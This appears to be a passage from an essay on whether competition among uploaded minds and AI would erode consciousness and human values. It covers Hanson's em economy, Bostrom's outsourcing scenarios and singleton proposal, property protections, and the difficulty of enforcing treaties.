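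Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that this would be bad for business. Workers who take breaks get more done, people notice problems when their minds wander that they would miss while focused, and love helps people maintain useful relationships. Evolution kept these traits because they helped our ancestors compete, so he expects employers to adapt rather than discard them. He adds that Alexander, who writes long essays on top of a demanding job as a psychiatrist, is the sort of person an em economy would copy, largely unchanged.

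Hanson's reply is a good one for the first ems, whose brains would work much as ours do. It is less comforting about later ems, because love would survive only while it was the cheapest way to keep workers cooperative. One reader of the reply pointed out that a company would prefer an em that did the same work with 10 per cent less processing power, so researchers could make a fortune by finding things to remove. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), doubts that even the first ems would be much like the rest of us. He thinks employers would copy the most robot-like people they could find, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Hanson offers no long-term assurances. He expects the age of ems to last only a year or two by the calendar, though that would be thousands of years to a fast em.

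### Whether minds would come apart

The scenario of mindless outsourcers assumes that modules can work as well in one mind as in another. Bostrom grants that such modules may be impossible. A mathematics module might have to fit a particular language module, and both might have to fit a particular executive module. The most efficient unit could then be a whole mind of roughly human size. He sees no strong reason to expect this, because human minds may be the best design only for human brains, which cannot copy their parts or connect them directly to parts of other brains.

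He also mentions economists' work on why firms exist, which suggests a limit to outsourcing. A company could buy every hour of typing and every phone call from a different supplier, but it hires staff because finding, briefing and checking all those suppliers would cost more than it saved. The editor's modules would have the same problem. A module that didn't know a novelist was proud and easily hurt might write an excellent letter that still lost the editor that client. Modules could share that information, but the more they shared, the more they would resemble a single mind.

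Hanson thinks engineers could copy a brain without understanding it, so they could make only a limited number of useful changes. He therefore expects ems to keep all the major human capacities, though perhaps with less inclination towards art, sex or parenting. That makes the second of Bostrom's scenarios more likely than the first, at least until people understand brains better.

Even if minds did split into parts, consciousness would disappear only if minds without it did better. *On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness* (2025) argues that engineers could build systems of any level of intelligence that weren't aware of their experience. If so, minds don't need consciousness to compete, but this, like Schneider's argument, doesn't show that consciousness is a handicap. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith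 suggests, like Schwitzgebel, that any mind that can model itself and the world might be conscious, in which case even the most ruthless winners would be. He considers the question open, and is less hopeful about pleasure and kindness to the weak.

Hanson expected ems to arrive while other kinds of AI were still less than halfway to human abilities. AI has advanced much faster, and nobody has uploaded a human, so recent writers tend to discuss the same pressures among AI systems. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that natural selection made animals selfish by making them compete for resources, whereas people select AI for being useful, which gives it no desire to dominate anyone. Uploads would be less reassuring because they would start with the drives that evolution gave humans. But Bostrom's outsourcers don't need to be selfish, because his first scenario requires only that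 people keep buying and copying whatever is most useful.

### Property and patience

If courts protected everyone's property, slower growers might keep what they had. Hanson predicts something like this for people who never upload. In his forecast, they could no longer earn wages, but they would own shares in an economy that doubled every few weeks. Their total wealth would rise quickly while their fraction of the world's wealth fell, so they would be outcompeted only in the milder sense.

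A reader in *Superintelligence 18*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, suggested giving uploads similar protection by counting all the copies of one person as a single citizen, with one vote and a guaranteed share of the economy. If the editor made a thousand copies of herself, they would have to live on her share, and the thrifty hobbyist next door would be no poorer. Another reader replied that the hobbyist would still have to defend her own share against more efficient neighbours, who might hack it, talk her out of it, or win elections and change the rules.

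Bostrom shares this worry about theft, and adds that no one yet owns most of the universe, so faster growers would claim it first. He has two further doubts about leaving the matter to the market. The tastes of hobbyists or their descendants might change over the ages. And although many people might want hobbyists to exist in the distant future, each would know that their own contribution made almost no difference, so too few would pay to support them.

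Carlsmith also considers whether people with good values could compete as hard as anyone until they are safe, then enjoy what they have won. A hobbyist who saved everything would grow by 10 per cent, like an outsourcer, and so would not fall behind. This might work if the competition eventually ended, but she would have to keep loving novels through centuries without reading any. She would also be at a disadvantage against what Carlsmith calls locusts, agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They might burn a whole galaxy's resources to reach the next one slightly sooner. A hobbyist wouldn't do the same, because it would destroy what she was competing for. Nor could she bargain with locusts to slow down, since they want speed itself.

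### A single power over everyone

Bostrom proposes changing which kinds of mind prosper. Banning outsourcing would waste its benefits, so he prefers to tax it and subsidise minds that keep their experience and their pleasures. In the growth example, if outsourcers and hobbyists have equal wealth and the government gives a twentieth of the outsourcers' gains to the hobbyists, who save it, both groups grow by 9.5 per cent.

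But if a neighbouring country consisted only of outsourcers and collected no such tax, it would grow by 10 per cent each period. Starting from the same size, it would own 99 per cent of the two countries' combined wealth after about a thousand periods. Competition between individuals would have become competition between countries, and the country that protected its hobbyists would lose. A government that saw this coming could abolish the subsidy at once. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a similar danger during very rapid growth, when countries that protect the environment or give digital beings legal rights could fall behind countries that do neither.

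Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could solve the problem, meaning a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level and no outside competitors. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance or a moral code that everyone enforced. It could leave most of life unregulated and allow many minds that felt nothing, as long as they did not crowd out minds that did feel.

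The danger is that a power strong enough to do this could do almost anything else. Bostrom admits that a singleton might become a permanent, global, oppressive regime. Assadi quotes Caplan's warning that a totalitarian world government could stagnate safely for ever, because it would have no freer neighbour to compare itself with and no rival to fall behind. Past tyrannies have ended partly because people could flee elsewhere or outsiders could defeat the regime. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require some limits on competition, but he compares the people who impose them to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children so that they could not overthrow him.

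Building such a power now would be reckless, because the dangers of unchecked government are familiar and nobody knows whether minds will split into modules or whether consciousness is a handicap. A narrower agreement to limit copying would address the cause of the falling incomes and leave much else unrestricted. Even that would be difficult, because a secret copy would need only a computer, and Hanson expects such a limit to require strong surveillance worldwide.

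Assadi thinks three things could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong cooperation between separate powers, or a lasting advantage for defenders over attackers. The sea gave hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands such an advantage before farmers had ships that could reach them. Suppose competition will decide the future unless at least one of these three things exists. Then someone who gives each an even chance of failing to appear, even if the others have not appeared, should put the risk of competition deciding the future at 12.5 per cent or more, assuming humanity survives.

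Cooperation between separate powers would avoid handing everything to one ruler, but each power would have to trust the others to keep their promises. Countries could deposit large sums that they would forfeit if they cheated, or jointly build machines to enforce a treaty. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest that shows how hard it might be to build such machines. Contestants had to write nuclear warhead inspection software that looked honest to expert judges but secretly allowed cheating. The winning program could accept an object containing very little fissile material as a real warhead, so a country could have claimed credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.
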